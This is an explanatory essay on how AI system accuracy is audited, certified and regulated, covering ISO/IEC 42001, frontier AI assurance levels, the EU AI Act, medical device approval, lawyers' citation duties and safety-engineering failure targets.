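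| What the examiner does | What the examiner finds | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs the tool on new tax questions | It gets 84% right | A buyer's questions may be harder |
| Checks the developer's test records | The developer calculated the 90% correctly | The developer's test may have been too easy |
| Checks how the company manages AI | Staff follow a written procedure for testing | The procedure may set no minimum accuracy |

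All three findings can be true of the same tool, but only the one based on new questions gives the buyer an independent error rate. A buyer who hears only that the tool was "independently assessed" can't tell which finding that refers to.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. ISO describes it as the first international standard to set requirements for an AI management system. "System" here means an organisation's policies, responsibilities and reviews, not a piece of software. TÜV NORD, a certifier, contrasts it with technical standards for the design of an individual AI system.

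According to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the certificate can cover a single department. A new company may be able to get one before it is fully operational if it can show that suitable procedures are in place. Such a company might not yet have a product to test for accuracy, so the certificate can't establish accuracy. Two companies could both hold it even if one releases tools with 95% accuracy and the other with 70%, as long as each manages its work as the standard requires.

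A certificate also has a limited scope. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, holds one for its management of AI across a listed set of services. It tells customers that the certificate doesn't extend to them, although it may make their own certification easier. Schellman, which holds accreditation from a US national body, issued the certificate. According to the standards seller iTeh, a newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, adds requirements meant to support certifiers' competence and consistency.

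A well-managed company should find and correct its errors sooner, so the certificate is still some evidence in a product's favour. A researcher could test how strong that evidence is by comparing the error rates of products from certified and uncertified companies.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) calls for a more demanding kind of examination, in which outside auditors use information that the public can't see to verify what the leading AI developers claim about safety and security. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits but does not plan to conduct them, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

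The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | At least several months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, incident records, staff interviews | That the parts examined are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
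| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models and training data, relevant internal messages, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat |

Suppose a company claims that it never releases a model that fails its safety tests. An AAL-1 auditor would read the policy and test the released model. An AAL-2 auditor would also rerun some of the company's tests and check the records to see whether staff followed the policy for this release. At AAL-3, auditors would watch the company make its release decisions for every model. At AAL-4, they would also search for models the company had hidden.

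AAL-1 and AAL-2 can therefore expose mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to expose fraud. Brundage and colleagues consider an AAL-3 conclusion highly likely to be true, but not certain enough to satisfy a very sceptical party when the stakes are very high. They intend AAL-4 for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

The levels grade the strength of the audit, not the quality of the system, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor. A buyer who sees "AAL-2" in an advertisement can't tell from it what the audit found. In the four-level ratings that Kim and colleagues proposed, by contrast, the upper levels describe the system itself.

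Even a favourable conclusion may have little to do with everyday accuracy. The audits would cover misuse, information security, social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, and unintended behaviour, which includes harm from unreliable performance. But when Brundage and colleagues compared these categories with 300 recent AI incidents, one case they left out was a machine learning book with invented citations, because the harm was not serious enough. A model that often invents sources could therefore still receive a favourable conclusion.

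Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can lead to a false conclusion about the rest. An auditor might test the safest public model and miss a riskier one that only staff use. Or the public service might be secure while the company stores the model's parameters carelessly, so a thief could steal them and run the model without its safeguards.

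They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January they judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They count METR's review of one of Anthropic's risk reports among the first AAL-1 audits. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models, and three of the paper's co-authors work there.

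The paper ends with eight recommendations:

- Fund public assessments of how many audits take place and how good they are.
- Create an official body to oversee auditors.
- Accredit auditors, with extra qualifications for specialities such as biosecurity.
- Protect auditors and researchers who test in good faith from lawsuits and account suspensions.
- Settle whether existing insurance policies cover harm from AI.
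- Require audits when governments buy AI, especially for health and defence.
- Invest in the technology that AAL-3 and AAL-4 need.
- Try out AAL-3, and later AAL-4, at the most advanced companies.

### Cost, secrecy, independence and standards

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, though they stress that these figures are rough. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. Automation may lower costs, but they concede that auditors may need to spend more on computing power as the risks grow. The leading developers can easily afford these sums, but a small company selling a legal research tool could not. The proposal doesn't cover companies that only build on other developers' models. Commenters quoted by NTIA, a US government agency, suggested other ways to save money, such as sharing the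 cost of writing audit standards and letting auditors ask specific questions instead of collecting all the underlying data.

Limiting auditors to specific questions would also help protect secrets. Auditors may need to see trade secrets, customer data or details that would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict conditions. Auditors of AI systems could work on the company's premises or divide the most sensitive information among team members. They must also keep their test questions from the company, which could train its models on them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The argument is therefore convincing for AAL-1 and AAL-2, which rely largely on queries,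 documents and interviews, but less so for the higher levels.

Independence is harder to secure, because the company usually chooses and pays its auditor. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor may hope for another contract. Brundage and colleagues point to the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. A commenter quoted in the NTIA report predicts that market incentives, if they have any effect, will favour "lax audits".

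The proposed safeguards include a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Other professions often set that limit at 10% or 15%, but there are so few frontier developers that AI auditors may struggle to stay below it. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. Qualified people are also scarce, and Kahn notes that AI companies often hire them away. Brundage proposes building teams from accounting firms, security testers, nonprofits and universities.

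OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is a good one, although Desai has a commercial interest in the answer because Schellman sells accredited AI assessments. Brundage and colleagues would give the job to a body like the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies, and would let it withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will lead to meaningful oversight.

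The lack of standards is probably the most serious objection, because even an honest auditor with full access needs criteria to judge the company against. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no detailed, generally accepted criteria exist for frontier AI. An auditor can check whether a company follows the law and its own policies, but existing laws often require little more than having a policy, so a company that promises very little can pass easily.

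Brundage and colleagues want experts to fill the gaps with criteria that keep the same aims while the tests change. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* likewise warns that fixed standards for AI quickly go out of date and contradict one another. But revising criteria often makes it harder to compare this year's audit with last year's. AILuminate's grades are hard to compare over time for the same reason, because the reference rate behind them changes.

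### An emotion detector that passed

A small case unrelated to frontier AI shows how much a pass depends on the criteria. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed software they had built themselves for an art installation called RIOT, so this was not an audit. A camera captures the viewer's face, and the film changes depending on whether the software detects anger, fear, calm or surprise. The assessment used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and covered two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness.

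The starting point was a copy of the installation's original model, which had an accuracy of 54%. Further testing showed that its average confidence was only about 27% and its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 1.38. A model that gave each of the four emotions an equal probability of 25% would have an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. The original model was therefore assigning almost equal probabilities to the four emotions, which could not have been known from its accuracy alone.

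The researchers redesigned the model, added training images and labelled them by apparent age, sex and race. The new version got 68.19% of its test images right, above the minimum of 60%. The researchers concluded that the model met the catalogue's requirements for both dimensions.

They also count a rise in confidence to 78.7% as an improvement in reliability. But if that figure is the average over all the test images, it is more than 10 points above the accuracy, so the new model is overconfident, whereas the old one was underconfident. Overconfidence is usually more dangerous.

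Autischer and colleagues don't explain where the 60% came from. It is far better than guessing, which would get 25%, but that doesn't make it good enough. One way to choose a threshold is to start from the consequences. Suppose that, compared with not using the system, each right answer does an amount of good *g* and each wrong answer does an amount of harm *h*. A system with accuracy *a* does more good than harm on average only if *ag* is greater than (1 − *a*)*h*, which means

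*a* > *h* / (*g* + *h*)

A threshold of 60% is right if an error does 1.5 times as much harm (*h*) as a correct answer does good (*g*). In an art installation, where an error only sends the film in the wrong direction, 60% may be stricter than necessary. If a clinic used the same software to notice distressed patients, and an error did nine times as much harm as a correct answer did good, the threshold would be 90% and the software would fail. The operator and the people affected know most about *g* and *h*, so a developer should not set the threshold alone.

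The 60% also applied only to the average. Accuracy was 45.61% for people aged 70 or over and 54.89% for blurred images. The researchers accepted the first result because older people are not the installation's main audience and more training images were hard to find, and the second because the operator can control the camera. Both decisions are reasonable for RIOT, and the researchers state that other uses would require fixing the problem with older faces first. But someone told only that the software had "passed on reliability" would not know about these exceptions.

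The pass is therefore decent evidence that the software suits this installation, but almost none that it suits anything else. The exercise was more valuable for finding faults, since it led the researchers to build a better model.

### The case for certifying results

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues for certificates that cover what happens when people use a system. Buyers can't tell trustworthy products from imitations, so they discount every vendor's claims, and a company that spends heavily on safety can't charge more for it. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners in which 73% thought companies with better responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

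One paper rated ten existing schemes, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act, and found that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. It proposes an independent certificate with several tiers. The lowest would use evidence that many companies already have, and higher tiers would require stronger evidence of good results in real use.

Three other fields provide precedents for grading and certifying AI systems. Medicine ranks evidence from expert opinion at the bottom, through observational studies, to randomised trials and systematic reviews at the top. LEED, a rating system for green buildings, awards four levels of certificate based on the credits a building earns in areas such as energy, water and materials. SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how a company protects customer data, became almost compulsory because corporate customers began to demand it.

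The medical analogy is the strongest. In the UK study of medical chatbots, only a trial with users could have revealed how little the chatbots helped them. LEED is a riskier model because it adds up credits from different areas. A building's water savings can reasonably offset a weaker score for materials, but a clear privacy policy can't offset wrong drug doses. SOC 2 shows that buyers can make a voluntary scheme spread, but it is weaker support for certifying results because it examines a company's security controls.

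Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that companies lack the necessary measurements, to which they reply that developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records that a certifier could standardise and verify. This works for evidence of risk, but they acknowledge that no mature, widely used measure of benefit exists, and the higher tiers depend on one. The second is that laws are more legitimate, to which they reply that laws take time and that certificates would add to them. The third is that buyers may care more about price and convenience. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept this, and conclude that the certificate has to become part of purchasing rules, insurance and investment decisions to have much effect.

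### When the system changes after the audit

A test result describes the version tested. Claude Code got worse in early 2026 because of changes to the software around its models. A certificate of its coding quality issued the month before would have been out of date, even if it had years left before it expired. Updates affect an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate less because it does not describe the product's performance.

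An update can cause problems even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose an update to System B fixes its errors on topic 10 but makes the system fail every question on topic 3. System B still scores 90%, but a user who still sends only topic-10 questions to an expert will now get a wrong answer to every question on topic 3.

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification" to deal with this. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and define which changes are large enough to matter. After such a change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until a review was complete. Auditors would examine slow-changing things, such as a company's management, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor the system's behaviour continuously. Similarly, an aviation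 organisation must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

There is no agreement yet on which changes to an AI system are large enough to matter. The AIQI Consortium says that consistent performance after retraining is an open challenge and that no widely adopted standard fully covers it. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

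Some changes are also hard to detect from outside. An auditor may be able to use statistical patterns in a model's answers to confirm that it is still the one the company submitted. But Brundage and colleagues note that there has been little research on detecting changes to a product's standing instructions or filters. One of the faults in Claude Code was a change of this kind.

Frequent re-testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose an auditor tests a system every week, and each test has a 5% chance of falsely signalling a decline. Over a year, a system that never changes has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵²). Cutting the weekly chance to 0.1% lowers the yearly figure to about 5%, but the auditor then needs about two and a half times as many questions in each test to keep an 80% chance of detecting a real decline of a given size. A buyer can avoid some of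 this testing by staying on a fixed version, if the vendor offers one, and re-testing before each switch.

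## What must be shown before AI is used in regulated work?

ISO/IEC 42001 certification and most AI audits are voluntary, but in some fields the law requires evidence about a product before anyone may sell it. The EU's AI Act will require accuracy that suits the task, and medical device regulators already require evidence for a stated use. Courts, by contrast, let lawyers use almost any tool but hold them responsible for whatever they file.

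### "Appropriate" accuracy in the AI Act

The AI Act's accuracy rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for hiring, education, law enforcement and courts, and many products that already need an outside safety check, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout a system's life. There is no minimum accuracy figure, but the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must declare the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use.

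*Recital 74*, in the explanatory introduction to the EU AI Act, ties the appropriate level of accuracy to the system's intended purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". These two standards can conflict. If the best hiring tools all wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, a new tool that does the same matches the state of the art but may still be unfit to reject anyone without human review.

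The choice of metric also matters, because a provider that declared only the 89.5% accuracy of the fracture tool in the earlier example would omit that it misses one fracture in five. The requirement that metrics be "relevant" should prevent this, but no finished standard specifies which metrics are relevant to which task. The Act's documentation rules require accuracy figures for specific groups of people as well as overall, but not for specific topics.

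*Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, treats some of these duties as yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has documented its error rates. Deciding whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use takes judgement. A provider can therefore complete all the paperwork for a system that isn't accurate enough.

### Who makes the judgement

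For most high-risk uses, the provider judges its own system. The European Commission's *Article 43* and the 2026 amendments set out three routes:

| Type of system | Who checks it against the Act |
| --- | --- |
| Hiring, education, law enforcement and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the official standards; otherwise an outside body |
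| Products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever checks the product under that law |

The outside examiner, called a notified body, is an organisation that a national authority has approved to check products. The Commission can extend outside checks to the other listed uses. Until it does, a company selling hiring software decides for itself whether the software's accuracy is appropriate, though authorities can investigate the product once it is on sale.

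### Late standards and later deadlines

Technical standards are supposed to spell out what the Act's general wording requires. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, has it listed in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement.

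Only one standard, EN 18286, has got that far, and Digital Policy Alert records it as taking effect on 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies that wrote it, state in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it covers a provider's quality management system. A company can therefore already claim the presumption for how it manages its work, but not for how accurate its product is.

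The accuracy standard is well behind. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, lists it as a working draft, while the companion standard on robustness has reached consultation. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the accuracy project. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry describes a document with terminology, requirements and guidance for every sector. Because the standard has to cover both exam marking and border control, it will probably set out how providers should choose, measure and report their metrics rather than a single pass mark.

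The gap affects providers of biometric systems. Article 43 sends them to a notified body if no official standard or Commission substitute exists, so for now none of them could check its own system. The process for developing the standards is also in dispute. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request to the Commission on 27 November.

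The delay also moved the law's deadlines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives late standards and late national preparations as reasons for amending the Act. The main rules for high-risk systems now apply from these dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
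| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by the date Article 15 starts to apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A company could therefore release a hiring tool in November 2027, make no significant changes to its design and never have to comply. If a public authority uses the tool, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

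The amendments may also narrow how Article 15 applies to products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already give equal or better protection, so that the matching parts of the Act need not also apply. Machinery is now in a group of products that the Act mostly doesn't regulate directly, and machinery law is meant to include equivalent requirements.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only bought time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, agrees that the core obligations are intact. The extra time is useful for accuracy only if the missing standard arrives well before December 2027, because providers need time to test their systems against it.

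### One device, one stated use

Medical device law starts with the narrower question of whether a device does what its maker says it is for. The Johner Institute explains that EU manufacturers must state a device's intended purpose precisely and validate the device against it. They must prove a diagnostic device's sensitivity and specificity and design its software to give repeatable, reliable results. In the United States, draft guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also covers testing in patient subgroups.

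One example is IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. In 2018 it became the first device the FDA authorised to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The FDA authorised it only for adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and only with photographs from one particular camera. The software looks only for cases that are more than mild.

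The main study enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre that had more detailed images. For the 819 patients with complete results, the figures were:

| | More than mild disease | Mild or no disease | Total |
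| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software refers the patient | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software clears the patient | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The sensitivity is 173/198, or 87.4%, and the specificity is 556/621, or 89.5%, which are the rates the FDA announced. In the study, 24% of all patients and about 73% of referred patients had the disease. At a clinic where only 10% of patients have the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 48% of referrals correct.

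The software gave no result for about 4% of the patients whose images the specialists could grade, and the two rates exclude those patients. A clinic has to send them to an eye specialist, so it needs to know this percentage too.

Even a study of 900 people can measure sensitivity only imprecisely in small subgroups. Only 198 of the patients had the disease, so the overall margin of error on the sensitivity is about 5 points. For a subgroup with 20 patients who had the disease, it would be about 15 points. Published subgroup results can therefore reveal a very large weakness but not rule out a moderate one.

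### Updates that a regulator approves in advance

IDx-DR's figures are for the version tested in the study. A manufacturer that plans to update its device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA approves it, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The Johner Institute's examples of such changes include retraining on more data and accepting images from another manufacturer's scanner. In June 2026 the FDA created a device class for software that measures features in radiology images and comes with such a plan.

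The AI Act has a similar rule. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but for a system that keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

If the plan allows each update to lower sensitivity by up to one percentage point from the previous version, ten updates could take a device from 87% to 77% without breaking the plan. The manufacturer can prevent this by comparing every version with the one the regulator authorised. The plan also needs minimum performance levels for important subgroups, because an update can improve results on a common scanner while making them worse on a rare one.

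### General-purpose chatbots

A chatbot can answer questions about a mole or chest pain without being a medical device. In both the US and the EU, whether a product counts as one depends largely on the use its maker intends, as shown by labels, instructions and advertising. Device law usually doesn't cover a model sold as a general assistant, but it does cover the same model sold as a skin cancer detector.

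US law also exempts some software for clinicians, provided it doesn't analyse medical images and the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption assumes that the clinician does review it. It doesn't cover software that gives such recommendations to patients.

The evidence required therefore depends more on what the seller claims than on what users do with the system. The UK study of medical chatbots found that people did no better with a chatbot than with their usual methods, but a company can sell a general assistant without running such a study.

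The AI Act has a comparable boundary. A company that turns a general chatbot into a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, becomes that system's provider and takes on the accuracy duties. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then supply documentation, technical access for testing and information about known failure modes. It doesn't have to do so if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and the company building the hiring tool would then have to find the failures itself. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models cover matters such as transparency and systemic risk, but don't require a given accuracy on any topic.

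The Act lists AI that helps judges research and interpret the law as high-risk, but not the same tool when a law firm uses it.

### Voluntary accreditation in health care

Hospitals also use many AI tools that no device regulator has assessed, and private accreditors have begun to fill this gap. Haywood's *Setting the Standard* describes several schemes for health care. In September 2025, the US accreditor URAC launched what Haywood calls the first nationwide certification programme for health care AI. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, has produced guidance with the Coalition for Health AI. DirectTrust bases its certification on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and the American Board of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine certifies individual professionals.

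These schemes certify different things. A doctor with a certificate may understand AI's limits well, but the certificate is not evidence about the tool the doctor uses. NIST's framework describes how organisations can manage risk but does not set an acceptable error rate, so certification based on it is closer to ISO/IEC 42001 than to the IDx-DR study.

Haywood lists eight things a good programme should demonstrate. One is clinical validity, which means that the tool performs accurately in real health care settings. Most of the others, such as clear responsibilities and traceable records, are about how people build and supervise the tool. Haywood cites a survey in which 49% of patients were uncomfortable with their health care providers using AI, and argues that certification can reassure patients. But the article gives no pass mark or measured error rate for any scheme. A hospital should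 therefore ask the accreditor for the test results behind a certificate, because without them the certificate gives patients little reason to believe the tool is accurate.

### Lawyers answer for what they file

US lawyers can use a legal research tool without a regulator's approval. But Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer who signs a filing to have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it, even if a program supplied the citations.

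In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Penalties have since become harsher. In July 2025, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines weren't deterring lawyers and removed three lawyers from the case. Two months later, in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. That court expects the lawyer responsible for a filing to have personally read and verified every citation in it.

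The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) is more flexible about work other than court filings. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In one of its examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not review every contract if they have already checked the summaries of a smaller subset and found them accurate.

Such a subset has to be fairly large. If a lawyer checks 30 summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 10% by the rule of three, or nearly 100 faulty summaries in a set of 1,000. The sample also has to resemble the rest of the work, because 30 accurate summaries of leases are weak evidence that summaries of loan agreements will be accurate.

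A lawyer who checks each answer can account for variation by topic better than a certificate can, because the lawyer knows the question, the place and the date. A careful lawyer would have noticed that the 30-day appeal deadline doesn't apply when a federal agency is a party. But checking citations won't reveal a case that the tool left out.

Review also gets harder as tools improve. Suppose a tool makes an error in 10% of its answers and a lawyer catches 95% of the errors. Then 0.5% of the answers are wrong after review. If a better tool errs only 1% of the time, but the lawyer has come to trust it and catches only half of its errors, 0.5% of the answers are still wrong after review. People without a lawyer may have nobody to check the answers.

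### Numerical targets in safety engineering

Safety engineers do set numbers. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. For a system that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, each level limits the average chance of a dangerous failure when someone needs it. For a system in frequent or continuous use, the limit is on dangerous failures per hour. The last column here is the number of trials without a failure that would show, with 95% confidence, that a system is within the upper limit for rare use:

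| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) | Trials without failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | About 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | About 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | About 30,000 |

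Rabanser and colleagues give a range of one failure in 1,000 tasks to one in 100,000 for unattended, high-stakes work, which matches safety integrity levels 3 and 4 in IEC 61508. The comparison is loose because IEC 61508 counts only dangerous failures of a safety function, while an accuracy score counts every wrong answer.

By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 by testing alone takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If an expert needs five minutes to mark each answer, marking them all takes 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 trials, and testing must start again after a significant update to the system.

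Aviation has a much stricter standard. For large airliners, guidance from US and European regulators limits a catastrophic failure condition to about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation.

Engineers therefore supplement testing by calculating hardware failure rates from data about the parts and by adding backups. If a system and its backup each fail once in 1,000 demands, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. But if a tenth of each one's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often.

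Article 15 of the AI Act also suggests redundancy as a way to make systems robust. Redundancy helps less when the backup fails for the same reasons as the original, and this problem looks severe for language models. In the Colombian law benchmark, models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so a second model is a much weaker backup than a second valve in a mechanical system. A person or a simple rule-based check is more likely to fail in different ways from the model.

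Software doesn't wear out, so its faults come from mistakes in its design. For this reason, IEC 61508 and the aviation software standard DO-178C require stricter development and checking methods for more critical software, instead of requiring developers to prove a failure rate by running it. Engineers can trace each requirement to the code that implements it, but nobody can yet trace requirements to the billions of parameters in a language model. Engineers therefore lack much of the evidence that lets them accept other software without hundreds of thousands of trials.

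### Does approval by intended use solve the problem of topics?

When a regulator approves a device for one task, one group of patients and one camera, it arguably removes most of the variation that makes an average score misleading. IDx-DR, for example, is used only to screen for diabetic retinopathy, so its score on unrelated tasks is irrelevant. Performance can still vary between patients and clinics, and subgroup results can partly measure that variation.

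A regulator could treat a less specialised product in the same way. System B got everything right on nine topics and everything wrong on the tenth. It would be unacceptable for use on all ten, but the regulator could approve it on the condition that it is used only for the other nine.

This works only if the approved use is narrow enough. An intended use such as "answers medical questions" covers dozens of specialties, and a seller could support it with a single average across them. Requiring separate evidence for each specialty would prevent this, but certifying an error limit for each topic can take tens of thousands of questions. Nobody can list everything people will ask a general assistant, so some uses would always lack evidence.

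The approved boundary also has to hold in practice. This is harder to ensure for a chatbot, whose text box accepts anything, than for a system that receives only images from a retinal camera. A company could add a filter that declines questions outside the approved topics, but the filter will make mistakes too. Suppose System B receives 1,000 questions, 100 of them on topic 10, and its filter blocks 90 of those and nothing else. The system then answers 910 questions and gets ten wrong, an error rate of just 1.1%. But a user who asks only about topic 10 will get answers to one in ten questions, all of them wrong.
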